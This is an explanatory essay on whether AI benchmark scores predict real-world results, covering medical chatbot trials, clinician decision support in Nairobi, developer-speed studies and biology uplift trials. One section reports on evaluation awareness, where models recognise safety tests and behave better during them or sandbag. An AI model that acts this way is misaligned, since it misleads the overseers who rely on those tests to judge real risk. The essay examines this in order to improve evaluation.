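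Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept only questions that had caused at least one model to fail, so the results don't show how often models fail at everyday requests. The results also don't show that models are less consistent than people, because the human volunteers answered each question only once. The volunteers scored 90.8% on the original questions, below the best models' scores. People did best on questions about pictures, while visual errors caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. If patients will send the clinic photos of their pill bottles, its manager shouldn't assume that an assistant with excellent scores on text can read them.

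The pattern also appears outside trick questions. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered 226 questions about satellite images three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 89% of the time, and right all three times on 85% of the questions. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 62% and 41%. Evaluators can fix this problem fairly easily by repeating each question and reporting both the overall accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly every time, much as Rabanser and colleagues did with agents.

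### When the model recognizes the test

Repeating a test won't help if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it threatens safety tests more than ability tests. A model that recognizes a chemistry exam could do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but recognizing the exam won't by itself supply the answers. A safety test examines whether a model will do something harmful that it is able to do, so a model that recognizes the test can pass by behaving well during it.

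Suppose the clinic's assistant would reveal another patient's records in 5% of real conversations in which someone asked for them, but in only 0.5% of the tests that it recognized. If it recognized 60% of the tests and treated the rest as real conversations, the clinic would measure a rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 2.3%, which is less than half the real rate. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines the evaluation differential as the difference between a model's behavior when it recognizes a test and its behavior on the same task when the situation looks like normal use. In this example, the differential is 5% minus 0.5%, or 4.5 percentage points.

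A benchmark can also make a model's behavior look worse than it would be in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness, notes that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

When developers release models, they now report on whether the models recognize that they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's tests, reports that the model mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. OpenAI found that training against scheming reduced covert misbehavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests.

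The tests that are easiest to recognize may also be the easiest to pass, so a link between awareness of being tested and good behavior doesn't prove that one causes the other. Experiments provide stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work showing that the rate of covert actions changed when researchers inserted thoughts about being tested into a model's written reasoning, or removed them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance, but the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

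Detecting that a model has noticed a test is harder when the model doesn't mention it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested in safety evaluations with how often it did so in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. This suggests that most of the tests did not look unusually artificial, but the report acknowledges that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

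#### Does this affect field tests?

A model can probably tell when it is being tested in a field test, although none of this research measured that. A volunteer acting out a symptom might paste in the study's instructions, describe the illness in unusually complete sentences, or ask the same question as 50 other volunteers the same afternoon. NIST's ARIA testers, who used their own diets and travel plans, would have been harder to identify, but its red teamers' attempts to break the rules might have looked a lot like a test.

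A live trial contains fewer signs of testing, because the patients have real problems and send the messages they would have sent anyway. The clinic should still make sure that the assistant's hidden instructions don't mention a trial. It could also use Beam's method to compare a field test with normal service, counting how often the assistant mentions being tested in each. That would be most useful for questions about safety. If the clinic only wants to know whether volunteers understand the replies, it matters less whether the assistant identifies them as volunteers.

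### What better benchmarks can fix

Faulty grading is the easiest of these problems to fix, though it takes skilled labor. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used paid engineers to review and repair its tasks, and it includes countermeasures against exploits already observed. OpenAI points out that AI models can now help find faulty tasks at a scale that used to be impractical. But SWE-bench Verified still had faulty tasks after expert review, so a benchmark needs checking for as long as people use it.

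Evaluators can control contamination and cheating with new questions and closer supervision, but they can't eliminate either permanently, because questions leak and more capable agents may find new loopholes. Tuning will remain a problem as long as a good score helps to sell a model. Varied tests make tuning less rewarding, because the easiest way to do well on many different tasks is to have the ability they're meant to measure.

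Better benchmarks help less with the other two problems, evaluation awareness and construct validity. Evaluation awareness could become more common as models improve, and realistic test conversations only make it less likely. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable and giving independent evaluators more access, which would help evaluators notice the problem but would not prevent it. Better questions alone cannot establish construct validity. That requires comparing results with something outside the test, and only 31.2% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

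The clinic could avoid several of these problems by writing its own test. If a nurse turned 100 of last month's phone calls into questions, removed anything that identified a patient, and kept the questions private, no vendor could have trained on them or tuned its product to them. The questions would also be closer to the clinic's work than a licensing exam. The nurse would need a colleague to check the answer key, and should ask each assistant every question several times. The clinic could then reasonably trust the score as a measure of how well each assistant answers such questions when they are written as clearly as the nurse's.

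## Do benchmark scores predict results in real use?

Suppose the clinic's four assistants score 92%, 88%, 81% and 74% on the nurse's 100 questions. When patients use them, they make the right decision about their care 52%, 51%, 48% and 46% of the time. The benchmark ranked the assistants correctly, but an 18-point spread in scores became a 6-point spread in results. If patients with no assistant make the right decision 47% of the time, the best assistant leads to five more right decisions per hundred patients, and the worst leads to one fewer.

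The claim that benchmarks predict results can mean that scores rank systems correctly, or that they show how much a system helps. The second claim is much harder to support, because measuring the benefit requires a comparison with people who work without the AI, and benchmarks don't include such a group.

### Members of the public with medical questions

The trial by Bean and colleagues, in which many people left out symptoms, also compared how well the chatbots did alone with how well people did using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at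 home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

When given the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of its answers named one.

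The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action, given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models' average fell from about 95% when they read the full case to 69% when they talked to a person. People then had to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency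 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on a scenario's topic with the results of the people who used that model for that scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

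The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap between the scores. With an average of about 24 questions per scenario, a true score of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points, which can hide a moderate correlation. The comparison is also mostly across topics rather than across models. It tests whether a model that does well on exam questions about meningitis also helps people who might have meningitis, but not whether the model with the best exam score helps people most.

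Tests with simulated patients predicted real results no better. When a model scored ten points higher with simulated patients on a scenario, real participants chose the right course of action only two to three points more often. Scores with simulated patients had no relationship to how well real participants named conditions.

There are other possible explanations for the poor results. The data date from August to October 2024, so newer models might do better. The participants were also paid £2.25 each to play patients. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written case can convey and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may be too frightened to do so. The study does show that a model capable of answering correctly 95% of the time can still fail to help the person who asks.

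### Clinicians in Nairobi

The same GPT-4o produced better results when trained staff used it. Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses the model to check notes as the clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red warning but can disregard the advice.

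Before relying on the advice, Penda had reviewers audit 100 visits that used an earlier version. They rated 85 of the outputs 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none harmful. But clinicians had to click a button to get the advice. They used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore made the next version run automatically.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda gave the new version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in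 roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% with it and 57% without it.

These gains took work. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda found the tool was responding too slowly and rebuilt parts of it. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached clinicians, and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group, for whom the tool ran silently in the background. GPT-4o was the default model throughout, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted that the benefit would grow.

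OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyze it and selected the physicians. The physicians judged care from written notes, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes instead of better care. The size of the gain also depended on the grader. The physicians' ratings showed a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors, while GPT-4.1's ratings, based on the same instructions, showed a 21.5% reduction.

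It is also unclear whether the patients were better off. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the AI group's patients and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had not answered.

A second trial at Penda measured patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. It was one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

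Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where the AI group had more patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is therefore probably more reliable, but it doesn't rule out zero benefit.

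Agweyu and colleagues also measured how much of the advice clinicians used. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

So good advice led to somewhat better decisions but no detectable change in patients' health. The better decisions may still have been worthwhile. About 98% of the control group's patients had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and a better diagnosis of high blood pressure might not affect a patient's health for years. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and learned from it. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with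 the tool triggered fewer red warnings over time, even on the first check of a visit.

### Programmers' speed

In an early programming trial, AI slowed developers down, although benchmark scores had suggested it would speed them up. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran the trial in the first half of 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

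The developers hadn't noticed this and estimated afterward that AI had cut their time by 20%, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. He suspects that getting much faster with these tools takes a lot of learning. The developers were also working on code they already knew well, where an assistant has less to add.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval overlaps slightly with the one from the original study.

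METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five would take nine hours each and five would take two hours each, cutting the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submitted only the five nine-hour tasks to the study, the measured saving would be 10%.

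An outside analysis of METR's data suggests that developers have some idea where AI will help. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If those are the tasks people tend to keep out of the experiment, the true speedup was larger than the measured one. METR also thinks the true speedup was larger, but regards its data as very weak evidence of its size.

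Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. The change from a slowdown to an apparent speedup therefore has several causes, including better tools, different developers and different tasks, and METR can't say how much each contributed.

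People report much larger gains when asked directly. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR asked. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that measured a slowdown. That estimate concerns value rather than speed, and the trial involved different people, but METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch, gave lower estimates than any other group.

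### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A good SWE-bench score might not save developers time, partly because code can pass the tests and still need fixing. In open-source projects, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. For a March study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

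The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged years ago, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds over time, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, METR reports a rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than with the benchmark's automatic grader, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

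METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. But METR made the task easier for the models by telling reviewers not to expect them to write tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to current models.

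### FrontierCode: putting the maintainer into the benchmark

If the problem is that automatic tests ignore what maintainers care about, a benchmark could test for those things. Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, released such a benchmark in June. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

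The maintainers turned their judgment into two kinds of criteria. Blockers are faults that would stop them from merging a change, such as a wrong result or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the points.

One task is to write a function that the whole program will use to print warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

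Programs check whatever they can, and a language model judges matters such as style. One check runs the tests written by the model being evaluated on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the problem. To find weaknesses in the grading, each author tried to write a bad solution that would pass and then a good one that the grader would reject.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the second version, appeared in October. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, for example whether a model told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere.

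| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

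The models rank in a similar order in both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order), but the gaps between their scores are very different. Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points in the old version and leads by 17 in the new one.

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, drops from third place to sixth, and it seems to have fallen because the model it is built on, Kimi K3, does badly on the new tasks. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by about 6 points in both versions of the benchmark, so the improvement from that training carried over to the new tasks. The drop is therefore not good evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older version.

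A FrontierCode score depends on both the share of tasks where a model clears the blockers and the share of points it earns on those tasks, so it is not a merge rate. A model could score 45% by clearing the blockers on 50% of tasks and earning 90% of the points on those, or by clearing them on 60% and earning 75%. The score also depends on which tasks are included. In the June version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

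I think FrontierCode improves on tests that only check whether the code runs. It probably narrows the gap that METR measured, but the best way to find out would be to show passing solutions to other maintainers without saying who wrote them, as METR did. Lu and colleagues write that any change meeting a task's criteria "would actually be approved". But METR's reviewers rejected 32% of changes their own projects had already merged, so one maintainer's criteria may not satisfy another. Even a perfect measure of whether a change is mergeable wouldn't show how much time the developer saved.

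### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology matters here because people fear that AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. The strongest models beat experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight digital benchmarks, and better than experts on three of the four that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

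The results were less dramatic when people did the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models. They worked without instruction on five tasks, three of which formed the core of the study.

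Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The AI group also got further through the steps of the tasks they didn't finish.

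So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one.

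Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which meant they expected AI to more than double the success rate. They overestimated both how much AI would help and how well people would do without it.

AI may have helped so much on written tests and so little in the lab partly because some lab work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models badly; for example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

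The models tested are old now, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do. Better models might give a novice much more help, but a higher score on a written test would not be enough to show that they do.

### Do scores at least rank systems correctly?

Most of these studies can't show whether benchmark scores predict results in real use, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. To test whether a benchmark's ranking of models matches their ranking in real use, researchers need to compare several models put to the same use.

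METR's study of maintainers, which covered five models, comes closest to answering this question. On the study's 95 problems, the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the automatic tests on 30 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 63. Maintainers also accepted far more of the newer model's work, so someone choosing between those two by their SWE-bench results would have picked the better one.

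Smaller differences in score were less useful. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more solutions from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet. Many of the extra solutions that passed had poor code quality. GPT-5 came within two problems of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tests, but its code quality was substantially worse.

It's also uncertain whether the benchmark exaggerates progress. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when it included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than test scores.

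The results for the three chatbots in the medical study are more confusing. Llama 3 was best at naming relevant conditions when given the whole scenario, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, and people who used GPT-4o listed the most in their final answers. Most of the differences in use were small enough to be due to chance. Three models are also too few to test a ranking, because there are only six ways to order them and a benchmark unrelated to real use would have a one-in-six chance of getting the order right.

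A benchmark that has become too easy can rank models unreliably. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Cognition, SWE-2 scores 92.8% and GPT-6 Astra 89.9%. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. A company with difficult work to do would be misled by the older test, where nearly every model listed is within five points of the others. These results show that which model scores higher can depend on the benchmark, but they don't show which model helps programmers more.

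The clinic could therefore give some weight to an 18-point gap between two assistants, as long as the benchmark's questions resemble those its own patients ask. It should give very little weight to a 4-point gap.

### Why the size of the benefit is harder to predict

The medical study shows how people can fail to benefit from a model that does well on its own. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts. In conversation with people, they named one about 68% of the time, and people's final answers included one only about 34% of the time.

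If a developer builds a model that names a relevant condition every time and nothing else changes, the result rises from 34% to 36%. If the developer instead finds a way to present the suggestions so that people keep them three-quarters of the time, the result rises to 51%. This is a simplification, since people sometimes thought of the right condition without the chatbot's help. But it explains why a benchmark score can keep improving while results in use barely move, because the score measures the step that was already working.

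Penda's advice in Nairobi was good from the start. Most of the improvement came at a different step, when clinicians began to act on the advice and errors fell further. Laboratory novices could understand the advice they received and still lack the skill to carry it out. The step that holds people back depends on who they are and what they're doing, and a benchmark score doesn't reflect those differences.

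Subtracting a standard amount from every benchmark score, such as 24 points from every SWE-bench score, would not reliably correct for this. In METR's study the gap was 18 points for one project and 23 for another, and it would presumably change again with newer models or with maintainers who let the AI revise its work. The correction also estimates only how often maintainers would accept the AI's work, not how much time it would save them. If the clinic's own assistant asks patients the right questions, a correction taken from the medical study would mislead the clinic by predicting a failure that the vendor had already fixed.

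## What real-world tests can and cannot establish

How much a real-world test can establish depends on its design. A clinic that tests an assistant on its own patients because it no longer trusts benchmark scores would be wrong to trust the results if the trial was too small, the patients who signed up were unusual, or the clinic measured the wrong thing.

A field test is good at finding problems that nobody expected, because one clear case is enough to show that a problem exists. If 10% of patients would misread the assistant's advice about doses, a group of 20 volunteers has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one who does. For a problem that affects 1% of patients, the chance is 18%. The test also gives only a rough estimate of how common a problem is. If two of the 20 volunteers misread the advice, the true share could be from about 1% to 32%.

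A randomized trial can show that the assistant caused a difference in results. Monitoring can show that a system is getting worse and catch harms too rare to appear in a trial, but it is a poor way to find the cause of either. If complaints double in January, the cause could be the vendor's latest update, the flu season or a new receptionist.

Not every study of real use can show cause and effect. A Stanford review of research on AI and learning found that only 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3%, could test for it, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The other 1,634 papers might show a lot about how students use AI, but they can't show whether AI was the reason students did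 better or worse.

### How many uses, and how many people

Suppose the clinic wants to be confident that its assistant gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 conversations in a row without a failure, because if the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of a run that long would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After n independent uses with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A trial of 500 conversations with no failures would show only that the rate is probably below 3/500, or 60 in 10,000.

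At 200 conversations a day, 30,000 would take the clinic 150 days, and a nurse who spent two minutes reading each one would need 1,000 hours. If one failure turned up, the clinic would need a total of about 47,000 conversations with no other failures. If the nurse noticed only half of the dangerous answers, the clinic would need twice as many conversations. It would need more if the conversations weren't independent, for example because the same few hundred patients kept asking about the same medicines.

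It takes fewer people to show that the assistant helps. Suppose half of patients reach the right care on their first try without the assistant, and the clinic hopes to raise this to 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

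(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the clinic needs about 390 patients in each group. The formula divides by the square of the expected rise, so a trial looking for half the benefit needs about four times as many people.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts methods from medicine, economics and psychology into 33 guidelines. It recommends a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because the field is young and a false positive could set a bad precedent. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.) According to the guidelines, testing whether AI helps one group more than another also takes about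 four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all.

| What the clinic wants to show | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3,000 conversations with no failures |
| Dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | 30,000 conversations with no failures |
| A rise in success from 50% to 60% | About 390 patients per group |
| The same rise, with a p-value below 0.005 | About 660 per group |
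| A rise from 50% to 55% | About 1,560 per group |
| A benefit 10 points larger for one half of its patients than for the other | About 1,550 per group |

Many uplift studies are much smaller than this. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, reports interviews with 16 people experienced in running such studies. The 16 studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial of that median size, split into two groups of 55, would have only about an 18% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

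Small trials also exaggerate. With 55 people per group, a difference has to be about 19 percentage points before it counts as significant at the 5% level. If the true benefit were 10 points, any trial of that size that found a significant benefit would report nearly double the real figure. When other researchers repeat a study in the social and behavioral sciences, they typically find an effect less than half as large as the original, according to *Principles and Guidelines*. The clinic should therefore be wary of a vendor's single small trial with an impressive result. (A study that scores people on a scale instead of pass or fail can sometimes manage with fewer.)

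The problem is worst in research on whether AI could help people make biological and other weapons, where missing a real effect could be dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies with human participants, including laboratory studies of eight and ten people. With five people in each group, the group using AI would need at least four more successes than the other group for the result to be statistically significant. The study of eight people reported no evidence that AI helped, but with so few participants, this is very weak evidence that it didn't.

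*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes running volunteers through a trial protocol. The researchers concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies. They wanted instead a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, and argued that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

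That is a good argument for watching people closely. If a volunteer ruins an experiment because the AI never mentioned a step that every biologist knows, researchers learn something they couldn't learn from a success rate. The argument is less convincing as a case against large trials. A developer that has promised to add safeguards once its model gives novices substantial help has a yes-or-no decision to make, and it can't judge how large the help is from a description of ten people. The 33 guidelines recommend both large trials and close observation, with researchers using interviews, screen recordings and chat logs to explain the numbers.

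### The system and its users keep changing

An AI model, unlike a drug, may change during a trial. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed was designing a cybersecurity study when the publicly available model began refusing more requests, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. Developers can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or tools around a model, often without announcing it.

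How much an update during a trial matters depends on who gets it. Suppose the clinic runs a 12-week trial and the vendor updates the assistant for every patient who has it after six weeks. If the old version raised patients' success by 12 points and the new one raises it by 4, the measured benefit will be about 8 points. The comparison is still fair because the clinic assigned patients at random throughout, but the figure doesn't describe either version. If the vendor gives the update to only some of the patients who have the assistant, it is hard to say what the trial tested.

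The vendor could address this by keeping one version fixed for the length of the trial, which both the interviewees and the 33 guidelines favor. But the result would show only how that version performed, and because the product keeps changing, that version may be gone before the clinic signs the contract. According to Taylor, the most advanced systems have a new release every six months, so the version tested in a year-long trial could be two models behind by the end.

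People's skill at using AI also changes. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little help from AI today but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can study how much AI helps people as they are now, or how much it could help them once they are good at using it, but they sometimes confuse the two.

Whether participants should be trained to use the AI depends on the decision the test will inform. The clinic should test untrained patients, because it won't train the ones who message at night. A developer that wants to know the worst its model could do needs participants who use AI well. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, most of the experts consulted thought that participants in such safety studies should already know how to use AI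 or receive training. Many had seen participants use the AI less than researchers expected, and some had seen them use it too much. To test a model's full potential, researchers may also have to remove its safeguards or help participants get around them.

### The comparison group uses AI too

A trial measures the benefit of an AI system compared with an alternative, and choosing that alternative is getting harder. One interviewee gave the example of studies of Copilot, an AI programming assistant, in which the programmers in the comparison group already had software that completed their code. The clinic could compare its assistant with the phone line, a web search or no help, and each comparison would give a different result.

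People in the comparison group may also use AI without permission, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients who don't receive the drug usually can't get it.

Suppose that using an assistant raises a patient's chance of reaching the right care from 50% to 60%. A clinic runs a trial in which it offers the assistant to half of its patients, and 60% of them use it. In the other half, 20% use a chatbot at home that works just as well. The success rates will be 56% and 52%, so the measured benefit will be 4 points instead of 10. To detect the smaller difference, the clinic would need about 2,400 patients per group instead of 390.

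The clinic can correct for this if it knows which patients in each group used AI. AI use differs by 40 percentage points between the groups, so dividing the 4-point difference in results by 0.4 gives the original 10 points. This works only if the offer affects patients solely by changing whether they use AI. The 33 guidelines recommend reporting the simple comparison between the groups first and the corrected figure as a check, because the simple comparison keeps the balance that random assignment created. The simple figure may also be more useful to the clinic, which can offer patients an assistant but can't make them use it.

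Researchers have tried to keep the comparison group from using AI by monitoring participants, blocking websites, handing out restricted laptops and offering an "amnesty" at the end so that people could admit to cheating without losing their pay. These measures work best in short, closely supervised studies, which are also the least like ordinary life.

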